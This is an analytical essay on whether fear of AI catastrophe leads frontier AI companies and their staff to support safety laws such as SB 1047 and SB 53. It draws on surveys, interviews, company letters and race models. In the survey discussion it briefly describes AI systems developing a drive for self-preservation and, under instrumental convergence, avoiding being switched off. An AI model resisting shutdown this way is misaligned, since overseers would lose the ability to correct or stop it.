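AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reports that 64 per cent of voters who worked in the tech industry supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in July 2024, and 17 per cent opposed it. The result would be striking if these voters were people who build AI, because OpenAI came out against the bill a month later.

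The poll's sponsor, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), had a stake in the answer because it is a think tank that uses polling to press lawmakers to act on AI's risks. Its question gave both sides' arguments, including opponents' claims that the bill would create needless red tape and drive companies out of California. But the case for the bill mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons, which may have made some respondents more favourable to it.

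The small number of tech workers in the poll is a bigger problem. AIPI polled 1,000 Californians and did not publish how many worked in tech. The results for tech workers, for everyone else and for the whole sample imply that tech workers made up about 8 to 14 per cent, or roughly 80 to 140 people. AIPI (2024) gives a margin of error of 5.2 points for the full sample, but the margin for a group this small would be around 15 points. Supporters clearly outnumbered opponents among the tech workers, but the poll can't show that tech workers were keener on the bill than other Californians, 58 per cent of whom supported it.

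Their support also depended on the question. In AIPI's detailed tables, 64 per cent of tech workers wanted Governor Newsom to sign the bill if it passed, but only 46 per cent wanted their own representatives to vote for it, and 36 per cent were unsure. The press release gives different figures from the tables for two provisions. Support for making developers liable for catastrophes is 60 per cent in the press release and 73 per cent in the tables, while support for compulsory testing is 70 per cent in the press release and 60 per cent in the tables.

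Most people who work in tech do not build AI. A random sample of about a hundred Californian tech workers would probably include at most one or two employees of a frontier AI company. The poll is therefore reasonable evidence that the wider industry did not share OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, but almost no evidence of what OpenAI's own employees thought.

### Who thinks the danger is overstated?

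Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied how experts who worry about catastrophe differ from those who don't. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

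Respondents rated how well they knew various technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. Their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. That last view was also common outside this cluster, and 77 per cent of all respondents agreed with it.

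The worried respondents also knew more AI safety terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals. For example, a system built to cure cancer and one built to win at chess would both have a reason to avoid being switched off, because neither could achieve its goal afterwards. People who knew this term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23).

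That correlation is weak. Its square, 0.053, is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences in opinion. Knowing only that a colleague had heard of instrumental convergence would hardly improve your guess about whether they feared catastrophe.

Another of Field's comparisons looks much stronger, but one of its two groups has only about 26 people. They were counted as knowing the term "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of this group, 15 per cent, or four people, agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the other respondents. The safety researchers could account for much of the gap, since they were likely to know the term and strongly rejected the statement.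 If all ten or so of them knew the term and none agreed with the statement, then four of the other 16 people in the group agreed, which is 25 per cent.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they have never encountered the arguments, not because they have considered and rejected them. It is also plausible that people who are already worried read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary that way. In a small experiment within Field's survey, each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. A short passage is a poor substitute for years of familiarity, so this is only mild evidence against Field's explanation. Zhang and colleagues had also found only a weak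 link between knowing about AI safety and wanting it to have a higher priority, and it was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

Field did not ask about regulation. The nearest question was when humanity should build AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 out of 5 to the statement that we can always turn AI off, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. The survey links respondents' knowledge to their beliefs, and their beliefs about control to how fast they want AGI built. But someone who wants AGI to come slowly may still oppose a particular law, or want companies to agree among themselves to slow down. The survey also offers no evidence about whether worried people are more willing to obey a rule.

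### Belief and attitude in the same people

No published survey appears to have asked AI company staff about both their fear of catastrophe and their support for regulation. The closest result for AI researchers comes from Zhang and colleagues. They asked 257 of their respondents how much priority safety should have and whether research institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it. Overall, 59 per cent supported such reviews. Support for review, measured on a scale from −2 to 2, was about a quarter of a point higher for each step up the five-point scale for safety.

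This link was unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in support. The two questions were also imperfect measures of fear of catastrophe and support for regulation. Wanting more safety research is different from fearing extinction, and scientists would run pre-publication review themselves, with no regulator or fines. Researchers might resist a state inspector much more than a discussion with colleagues, or they might prefer a law because it would bind their competitors too.

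In the same survey, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers whether they opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons and whether they supported Google's decision to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon computer-vision project. Opposition to the weapons explained several times as much of the variation in support for Google's decision as the safety question explained in support for review. Here the belief and the policy were about almost the same thing. Someone who thinks it wrong to build weapons that choose their own targets has an obvious view of a military AI contract, whereas a general wish for safety is compatible with many policies. Fear of extinction may similarly predict support for a ban on superintelligence better than it predicts support for SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish plans and report incidents.

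Strong moral objections can also lead researchers to say they would act. Of those who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 42 per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation took it up. Saying so in a survey carries no risk, and some would surely reconsider if they stood to lose their income. Still, the answers suggest that attitudes can have consequences inside a company when people see an issue as clearly a matter of right and wrong.

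*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of the American public, has a better design. It examines how people's perception of AI risk and their trust in government, companies and AI itself relate to their support for mild or strict regulation. Trust is important because two people who fear AI equally could reach opposite views of a bill if only one of them trusts the regulator. Pew's results suggest that many experts lack that trust.

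The nearest equivalent for frontier AI companies is a set of interviews from August and September 2025, reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The researchers interviewed included at least seven scientists at frontier AI companies and four who had left such companies. Interviewers asked them both about the risks of AI that automates AI research and about where regulators should draw red lines, but the group is far too small to reveal a correlation between the answers. The July 2026 open letter has enough people (1,386 signatures, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026)) but no risk estimates.

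### What scientists say about being governed

These surveys find only weak links between fear of catastrophe and views on regulation, but they don't show how someone could believe in a catastrophic risk and have no strong view about rules to prevent it. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (2022), Nathan and Hyams interviewed fifteen researchers and technologists, about half of them in AI and half in biotechnology. Most worked in the United States, and more than a third were at the top of their field. Nathan and Hyams submitted the paper in January 2021, so the interviews predate ChatGPT and all of the safety laws now in force.

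They call their first theme the "engineering mindset", an overriding interest in how things work and in building them. A senior AI researcher found thinking about policy "boring and distressing" and preferred building the technology. An epidemiologist thought governance important but left it to people with a passion for it. These scientists treated governance as an optional interest, though they neither denied the danger nor opposed rules. This attitude could weaken any correlation between fear and support for regulation, because some people who see a risk never form an opinion about the remedy. It might also explain some of the "not sure" answers in surveys, such as those from 21 per cent of Pew's experts.

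Interviewees often described their colleagues as indifferent or hostile to governance and themselves as exceptions. One said most people doing technical AI research would largely oppose any governance of their work. Nathan and Hyams say scientists may care more about policy than they admit to one another, or the study may have attracted the few who do care. If the first explanation is right, company staff could underestimate how many of their colleagues would support a safety law, and keep quiet for that reason.

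The second theme is self-government. Several interviewees thought that scientists had to help govern their own fields because nobody else had the expertise, though one AI expert also warned of putting "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop". In biotechnology, some pointed to a voluntary consortium of companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from buying the genome of a dangerous virus. The consortium covered about 80 per cent of orders, so a determined buyer could try the companies that handled the rest. One interviewee said that biologists did not especially want to govern themselves but could not get anyone else to do it. People can therefore favour self-government out of resignation, and those who do might welcome a competent regulator.

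The third theme is incentives, as interviewees explained their fields' behaviour mainly through money and careers. Technical work pays best, so people who could design good policy leave Washington for California. A biologist who had improved governance in practice looked for arrangements that also benefited the people who had to follow them, and explained them openly without trying to convince anybody. By this reasoning, a company's staff might accept a safety rule because it protects the firm from a ruinous accident, whatever they believe about extinction.

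Beliefs play a larger role in the fourth theme, norms and persuasion. Interviewees expected a prominent disaster to change their fields' culture quickly. A few mentioned effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to try to do the most good and has taken catastrophic risks unusually seriously. One AI researcher said that people in or near this movement were often the ones who kept working on governance, because they were organised about their priorities. If so, fear of catastrophe may lead to lasting interest in regulation mainly among people whose community treats it as their responsibility. Many of Anthropic's early hires were effective altruists, so the link could be stronger there than in the profession as a whole. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common any of these attitudes is, and nobody has tested whether belonging to such a community has this effect.

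### Politics as a rival explanation

Staff may also want regulation for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) reviews research on the power and values of AI developers and adds new data. It finds that developers' values and ideological orientations differ significantly from those of the wider public. An earlier study by the same researchers, described in the Institute for Future Studies' *Why AI is so alert to racism*, found that tech company employees also differ from their bosses, who are significantly more conservative.

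Political differences could matter more than fear of catastrophe. In AIPI's poll, 71 per cent of Democrats and 44 per cent of Republicans supported SB 1047, a gap of 27 points, while tech workers and other Californians were only 6 points apart. If staff at an AI company are more left-wing than its management, they may be keener on a safety law for the same reason they are keener on other business regulation. Fear of catastrophe and support for the law would then appear in the same workforce without the fear causing the support. A staff survey would need to ask about both politics and risk to separate their effects.

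Selling and Strimling call current research on developers "limited and often contradictory" and ask for more. The surveys above have both faults. They sample conference authors, professors or tech workers in general, because those people are easier to reach than the staff of a few secretive companies. Some of the contradictions come from asking different questions. Pew asked about AI in general, and its experts mostly feared too little regulation. A few months earlier, Dreksler and colleagues had asked researchers about conscious machines, which few of them thought existed, and the researchers split almost evenly on whether to regulate immediately. Surveys of attitudes also don't measure how much power developers have to act on them, which Selling and Strimling describe as underexplored.

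## Why might fear of catastrophe make a company welcome rules or resist them?

Fear of catastrophe can push a company either to support regulation or to oppose it, which may be why the link between fear and support is weak. An executive who thinks AI might kill everyone has a reason to want a law that slows all AI companies down. The same executive may also think their own company is the most careful, and so oppose any rule that might let a less careful rival overtake it. Which way they lean depends largely on their other beliefs about rivals, officials and the particular rule.

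### Reasons to welcome a rule

A company that fears catastrophe may want what the regulator wants. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes this position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares frontier models to aircraft. He wants a qualified third party to test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed. A company that would hold back a dangerous model anyway loses little from such a law, and it gains if an outside tester notices something its own staff missed. Such a company is also likely to comply when nobody is checking.

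A company may also want a rule because it would bind its rivals. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. If he is right, a company that wants three more months of testing can take that time without falling behind only if its rivals have to wait too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and called on governments to make other frontier companies do the same. The July 2026 open letter on pacing AI development rests on similar reasoning. Its signatories accept that no company can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's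 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

A company with this motive could sincerely want everyone else to obey a law and still be tempted to break it. To outsiders, its support for the law may also look just like regulatory capture.

### Reasons to resist one

Someone who fears catastrophe can still think that a particular rule misses the real danger. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so laws written then might have created pointless paperwork "while missing the most crucial sources of actual risk". Anthropic therefore preferred to start with transparency laws, which would produce evidence for stricter laws later. Amodei has a similar objection to the 2023 proposals to pause AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that the models of the time were too weak to teach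 researchers much about dangerous ones, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

*AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, an Interconnects essay from outside the frontier companies, was written just after the veto of SB 1047. The essay describes AI safety culture as central to introducing AI well, but agrees with Governor Newsom's objection to regulating models by their size.

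Companies can easily abuse this objection, because every bill misses something. The objection is more credible if a company describes a rule it would accept and then supports that rule when a legislature takes it up. The objection should also weaken as the danger becomes clearer. Amodei now says that transparency is no longer enough, which fits his earlier reasoning. If a company's objections stayed the same after several years of new evidence, the company probably had another reason for them.

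Distrust of officials is a broader objection because it applies even to a well-aimed rule. Amodei cites the argument, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. AI companies have most of that information, since they hold the models, the test results and many of the people who can interpret them. Congress can also take several years to act, and AI may change completely in that time. Amodei concludes that the power to block a model should be limited to the four dangers and protected against political favouritism. Another executive could conclude from the same premises that no such power should exist.

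Fear can make this distrust matter more. If a wrong decision about a model would cost a company a few million dollars, its executives may be willing to let an official decide. If they think it could kill everyone, they will want the best judge to decide, and many people believe that they themselves are the best judge. This belief may be common among AI researchers, since in 2019 they trusted several AI companies more than the US government.

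The most far-reaching reason to resist a rule is the belief that AI is safer in one's own hands. Amodei defends a version of this belief in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that many organisations can build powerful AI, so it will arrive whether or not any one company takes part, and its danger will depend on how people build it. He concludes that a careful company can make the overall risk lower than if it did not exist, by developing safety methods for others to copy and showing that caution is compatible with commercial success.

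He also describes how good practices spread. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" works best if Anthropic is in the lead. Amodei admits a tension here, since being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

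This argument is compatible with regulation, and the same essay proposes principles for a new law. But it counts against rules that would stop a careful company while others carried on. Amodei calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. A company with this belief will therefore respond to a bill differently depending on whether the bill would preserve or threaten the company's lead.

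Other company leaders have made similar arguments. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, notes that Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI has described US-led AI as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Rival companies can't all be the safest, so at least some people who believe this about their own company must be wrong.

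### Does fear serve to justify building?

Critics reply that fear of catastrophe has become a reason to build what people fear. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions, and instead describe themselves as locked in a race to make those products more powerful.

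Bengio does not assume that people in these companies are lying. In an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he writes that he once fell into "motivated reasoning" himself. He could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm, so he told himself that the risks were remote and that others would fix them in time. Company leaders who warn of catastrophe have not made that mistake, but the same motive could lead someone to accept that the danger is real and still conclude that the most responsible thing to do is the job they already have.

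Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also grants that Amodei is sincere, but argues that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any that got in its way. He especially criticizes the plan for embedded evaluators. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because governments require it, he argues, whereas evaluators at Anthropic would have no such backing and might hope for a much better-paid job at the company. He compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

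Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, makes a cruder charge, calling existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. The statements that staff made against their own interests in September are evidence against that charge. Karpf's criticism is harder to answer because it applies to sincere people too, but it doesn't show that the proposals would fail. A careful company naturally gains from a rule that requires care, just as a restaurant with a clean kitchen gains from hygiene inspections.

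Interconnects attributes the problem to money. The next generation of models would cost on the order of $100 billion, and only a company that appears normal to investors or is already very rich can raise that much. Commercial pressure can then override a safety culture even if everyone in the company still believes in it. Anthropic said repeatedly at its founding that it did not want to contribute to an arms race, yet by autumn 2024 many people thought it had the strongest public model.

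Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Whether the company has made AI safer then depends on what would have happened without it. If its rivals would have moved just as fast, having a careful competitor probably made AI safer. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about rival powers, argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that holds for companies too, a careful company in the lead could add more danger by speeding up its rivals than it removes by setting a good example. Nobody can observe the industry as it would have been without Anthropic, so evidence is unlikely to settle the question.

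### The race to the precipice

The standard model of this problem predates all the frontier AI companies except Google DeepMind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

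A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, its AI is more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

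*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

and if this comes to 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent. If enmity is half as strong, two teams both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

Every team in this model knows exactly how dangerous its AI is, and none thinks any outcome is worse than disaster. They still cut corners on safety, so knowing about the danger isn't enough to prevent the race. Enmity between teams also matters a great deal. A company that thinks a rival would misuse powerful AI has high enmity in the model's sense, even if its own intentions are good. A company's strong belief that only it can be trusted with the technology can therefore increase the risk for everyone.

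Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can increase the danger. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 per cent if each team knows its own skill, and stays at that level if the teams also know each other's. A team has more to gain from cutting corners when it is weak or has a rival close behind, and a team with more information can tell when it is in that position.

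### Later versions of the model

*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as a series of rounds. Unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but run a growing risk of a setback that hurts only them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that others discover unsafe conduct, in which case the developer earns nothing. These models give some support to worries about bad rules. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing all unsafe conduct can reduce social welfare in some short races, because it discourages innovation that would have been worth the risk.

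*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a race of this kind on people. Participants played in pairs, each choosing repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice paid more and moved the player forward 1.5 steps instead of one, but it added to the player's risk of a setback. This risk could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

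Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so or when they were falling behind. These findings about rivals and falling behind are tentative because they came from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after their main predictions had failed. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a shared catastrophe. Still, the results suggest that a company's position in the race could matter more than how frightened its people are.

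Economists disagree about whether greater danger of a catastrophe that hurts everyone leads to restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that care only about profit and can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, restraint is the only one when it is high, and either can last in between.

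The boundaries depend on the speed of safety research relative to full-speed development (*g*), how much a firm's own progress raises its profit (α), and how much a rival's progress lowers it (β). Restraint becomes possible when the risk from racing exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β), and racing stops being stable when the risk exceeds (1 − *g*)α. For example, safety research might move at half the speed of full-speed development, and a year of full-speed development might raise a firm's own profit by about 20 per cent and lower its rival's by about 10. Restraint would then be possible if racing carried a risk of more than about 5 per cent a year, and racing would stop being stable above about 10 per cent.

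Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be even easier if firms cared about the harm to everyone else. So perceived risk and concern for others could both matter, though in their model selfish firms sometimes slow down without either a rule or a safety culture. This makes real examples of restraint hard to interpret. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei disclosed in late November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed training. No binding rule appears to have required the delay, so it could be evidence of a strong safety culture. It could also reflect self-interest, because in the model a firm that is far enough ahead pauses purely to protect its profits, and two months earlier Karpf had described Anthropic as the winner of the race.

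Fudenberg and Koh almost reverse Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion about information. In their newer model, a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product has time to build a lead before its rival reacts, so secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. The conclusions differ because teams in the older model choose their safety level once, whereas firms in the newer one can watch each other and respond. Frontier AI companies release models every few months and follow each other closely, so the newer assumption seems more realistic. It gives companies that want restraint a reason to welcome outside evaluators.

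Tan's model implies that greater danger doesn't deter either side from deploying an advanced AI first. Each side compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. Let π be the chance that the AI is safe and *D* the loss each side would suffer in a disaster. Both sides expect to lose (1 − π)*D* whoever deploys, so this loss cancels out of the comparison, and even an enormous *D* gives neither side a reason to wait.

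The result is worse if a company believes that its own AI is safer than its rival's. Deploying first then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium: *D* × (π for its own AI − π for the rival's), where *D* is the harm a disaster would do and π is the chance that an AI is safe. If a company puts the harm at 100, and thinks its own AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 80 per cent, the premium is 10. If it puts the harm at 200, the premium is 20. Under these assumptions, the more a company fears catastrophe, the stronger its reason to deploy first.

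This argument depends on the rival deploying anyway. If one side's restraint makes the other more likely to hold back, the danger no longer cancels out. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon consider players who choose before the race has begun. In Tan's account of their work, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of going first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), who write about states, call this a trust dilemma, in which both sides would rather hold back together but each has to believe that the other will.

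Large rewards can also keep a race going. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that above a certain market size, firms race even though each expects to lose from achieving artificial general intelligence. In such a market, a company could want a common rule but keep racing until there was one.

### An illustration with two companies

In this example with invented numbers, two equal companies each choose to race or to take care. The winner gains 30 if no disaster occurs, and each company loses 100 if one does. A company that races beats a careful rival, while companies that make the same choice are equally likely to win. The chance of disaster is 20 per cent if both race, 15 per cent if only one does, and 5 per cent if neither does.

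If both companies race, each has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and a 20 per cent chance of losing 100. If it avoids disaster, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Its expected result is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 100 = −8. The table shows the results of this calculation for each combination of choices. Its first row is for a company that sees no risk, and the other rows are for companies that see higher risks or trust themselves more.

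| What the company believes | Both race | It races alone | Rival races alone | Both take care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no risk | 15 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Chances of disaster are 20, 15 and 5% | −8 | 10.5 | −15 | 9.25 |
| Chances are one and a half times as high | −19.5 | 0.75 | −22.5 | 6.4 |
| Chances are twice as high | −31 | −9 | −30 | 3.5 |
| Chances are twice as high, but only 20% if it races alone | −31 | 4 | −30 | 3.5 |

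With the original chances, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing gets it 10.5 instead of 9.25 against a careful rival, and −8 instead of −15 against a racing one. This creates a prisoner's dilemma in which both companies race and get −8, although both would get 9.25 if they took care. A rule that makes both take care is worth 17.25 to each of them, but it is worth nothing to a company that sees no risk, which expects 15 either way. If only the company that fears catastrophe campaigns for the rule, that fear explains the difference even though the two have identical businesses.

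Once the rule is in force, each company could secretly break it. A company that sees the risk would gain 1.25 by doing so (10.5 − 9.25), and a company that sees none would gain 15. If the regulator has a 25 per cent chance of catching them, the fine must be more than four times the gain to deter them, or more than 5 for the first company and 60 for the second. The first company's belief in the risk, which made it want the rule, also makes it much easier to police. Even so, if each unit were $1 billion, its fine would have to exceed $5 billion, which is five thousand times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. Raising the chance of detection to 50 per cent would halve both fines.

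But a company that fears AI can be almost as tempted to cheat as one that doesn't, if it trusts itself to be careful. Suppose the first company accepts the original figures but thinks the chance of disaster if it raced alone would be 5 per cent instead of 15. It now expects 23.5 from secretly breaking the rule, a gain of 14.25, so the fine must exceed 57 to deter it.

Greater fear also changes whether a rule is necessary. If the chances of disaster are one and a half times as high, each company does best by copying its rival. The outcome is then stable whether both race or both take care, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, and a rule may only have to reassure each company that the other will comply. If the chances are twice as high, taking care is best whatever the rival does, so two companies that both see this danger need no rule. But if the rival sees no risk, it will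 race. The frightened company then expects −30 without a rule and 3.5 with one, so the rule is worth 33.5 to it, nearly twice as much as before. A company's support for regulation may therefore depend as much on how worried it thinks its rivals are as on its own fear.

A company's confidence in itself also affects whether it wants a rule. With the chances of disaster doubled, racing alone carries a 30 per cent risk. If a company thinks the risk would be only 20 per cent when it is the one racing, then racing against a careful rival again looks better than being careful too, with an expected result of 4 against 3.5. It would then prefer a careful rival and no rule to a rule that bound them both. If it is wrong and the risk is really 30 per cent, its expected result from racing is −9.

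Leaders' values can have the same effect as their beliefs. The figure of 100 covers only the company's own loss from a disaster. If its leaders also count some of the harm to other people and put the loss at 200, taking care is better than racing when the rival is careful (4.25 against −4.5), even at the original chances of disaster. They would still race if the rival raced. Two companies could agree completely about the risk but respond differently to a law because one cares more about outsiders.

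The example is much simpler than reality. There are more than two frontier AI companies, and some are in China, where American or European rules may not apply. Real companies choose many times and can punish a rival that breaks an agreement, which could make restraint easier. They also care about customers, investors and politicians, and nobody knows the true chances of disaster. The rule in the example costs nothing to follow and targets exactly the right behaviour, so the example excludes two reasons for resisting rules, distrust of officials and the belief that a rule misses the real danger.

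The example also assumes that each company has a single estimate of the risk. In a real company, the researchers might accept the original figures while the head of lobbying sees no risk. The rule would then seem worth either 17.25 or nothing, depending on whose estimate management used.

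## Do companies that warn of extinction support safety laws?

OpenAI and Anthropic took different sides on SB 1047 in letters both sent on 21 August 2024, although both chief executives had signed the extinction statement. Companies' responses to the EU's Code of Practice matched their leaders' warnings more closely. Meta, whose leaders dismissed the danger, was the only one of the five large American developers to reject the code outright.

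### Leaders' warnings and company positions

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has collected what company leaders say about extreme risks. The chief executives who signed the 2023 statement were Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Anthropic's president and two other co-founders signed too. Sundar Pichai, who runs DeepMind's parent company Google, told a 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out.

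At Meta, Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, called fears of extinction "complete B.S.", and Mark Zuckerberg described deception by AI as a longer-term, theoretical risk. Two co-founders of xAI signed the statement. The institute does not list Elon Musk as a signatory, but he told senators in 2023 that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero".

The table lists these views alongside each company's business and its positions on the main laws. A dash means the company's official position on that law is unclear.

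| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (with DeepMind) | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders on extinction | Amodei signed the 2023 statement | Altman signed it, but sounded calmer by 2025 | Hassabis signed it; Pichai stresses the risk of missing out | LeCun dismissed the risk (2024) | Musk warned of it (2014, 2023, 2024) |
| Main income | Access to models, mostly for businesses | ChatGPT subscriptions and access to models | Advertising and cloud computing | Advertising | Subscriptions and access to models; now part of SpaceX |
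| Model weights | Closed | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Open for its Llama models | Open for some older models |
| SB 1047 | "Support if amended" (July 2024); benefits likely outweigh costs (21 August 2024) | Opposed (21 August 2024) | Opposed unless amended (summer 2024) | "Significant concerns" (summer 2024) | Musk personally in favour (26 August 2024) |
| SB 53 | Endorsed (8 September 2025) | Wanted other commitments to count as compliance (11 August 2025); wanted a stronger law (21 August 2026) | — | — | — |
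| RAISE Act | Supported (December 2025) | Supported (December 2025) | — | — | — |
| EU Code of Practice | Agreed to sign (July 2025) | Agreed to sign (summer 2025) | Agreed to sign, with reservations (July 2025) | Declined (July 2025) | Signed the safety chapter only (July 2025) |
| Federal override of state laws | Only if the federal law is at least as strict as its own proposal (June 2026) | In favour for frontier safety (June 2026); backs state laws until Congress acts (September 2026) | Hassabis prefers national rules to a patchwork of states (July 2026) | — | — |

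### Two letters about one bill

Anthropic had first asked for changes to SB 1047 in July 2024. It objected mainly to a new state agency that would have issued detailed guidance and enforced it before any harm had occurred. The legislature then dropped the agency and narrowed the enforcement powers, but it left some of Anthropic's other complaints unresolved, including that the deadlines for reporting incidents were too short and that the whistleblower protections were too broad and open to abuse.

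Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the amended SB 1047 was probably worth having, but added "we are not certain of this". In the letter, Amodei argued that some companies still had no safety plan and that nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. The bill would have required companies to have a plan and be honest about it, and would have tied their liability for a disaster to the plan's quality. Amodei described the burden as feasible "for companies like ours".

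This was lukewarm support at best. A year later Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had had "mixed feelings" about the bill. The company was also one of the firms that had helped weaken it.

Still, the company's later conduct suggests that its objections were sincere. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic said it would accept a law that required companies to publish their safety practices, gave them incentives to make those practices effective, and had as few side effects as possible. It also predicted that more prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, praising the bill for relying on disclosure instead of technical mandates. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) held its hearing on the amended bill three days later, so the endorsement could still affect the outcome. In June 2026, a little under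 two years after the letter, Amodei called for binding rules.

In a letter about California's AI safety bill (OpenAI, 2024), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the federal government should regulate frontier models because biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Senator Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

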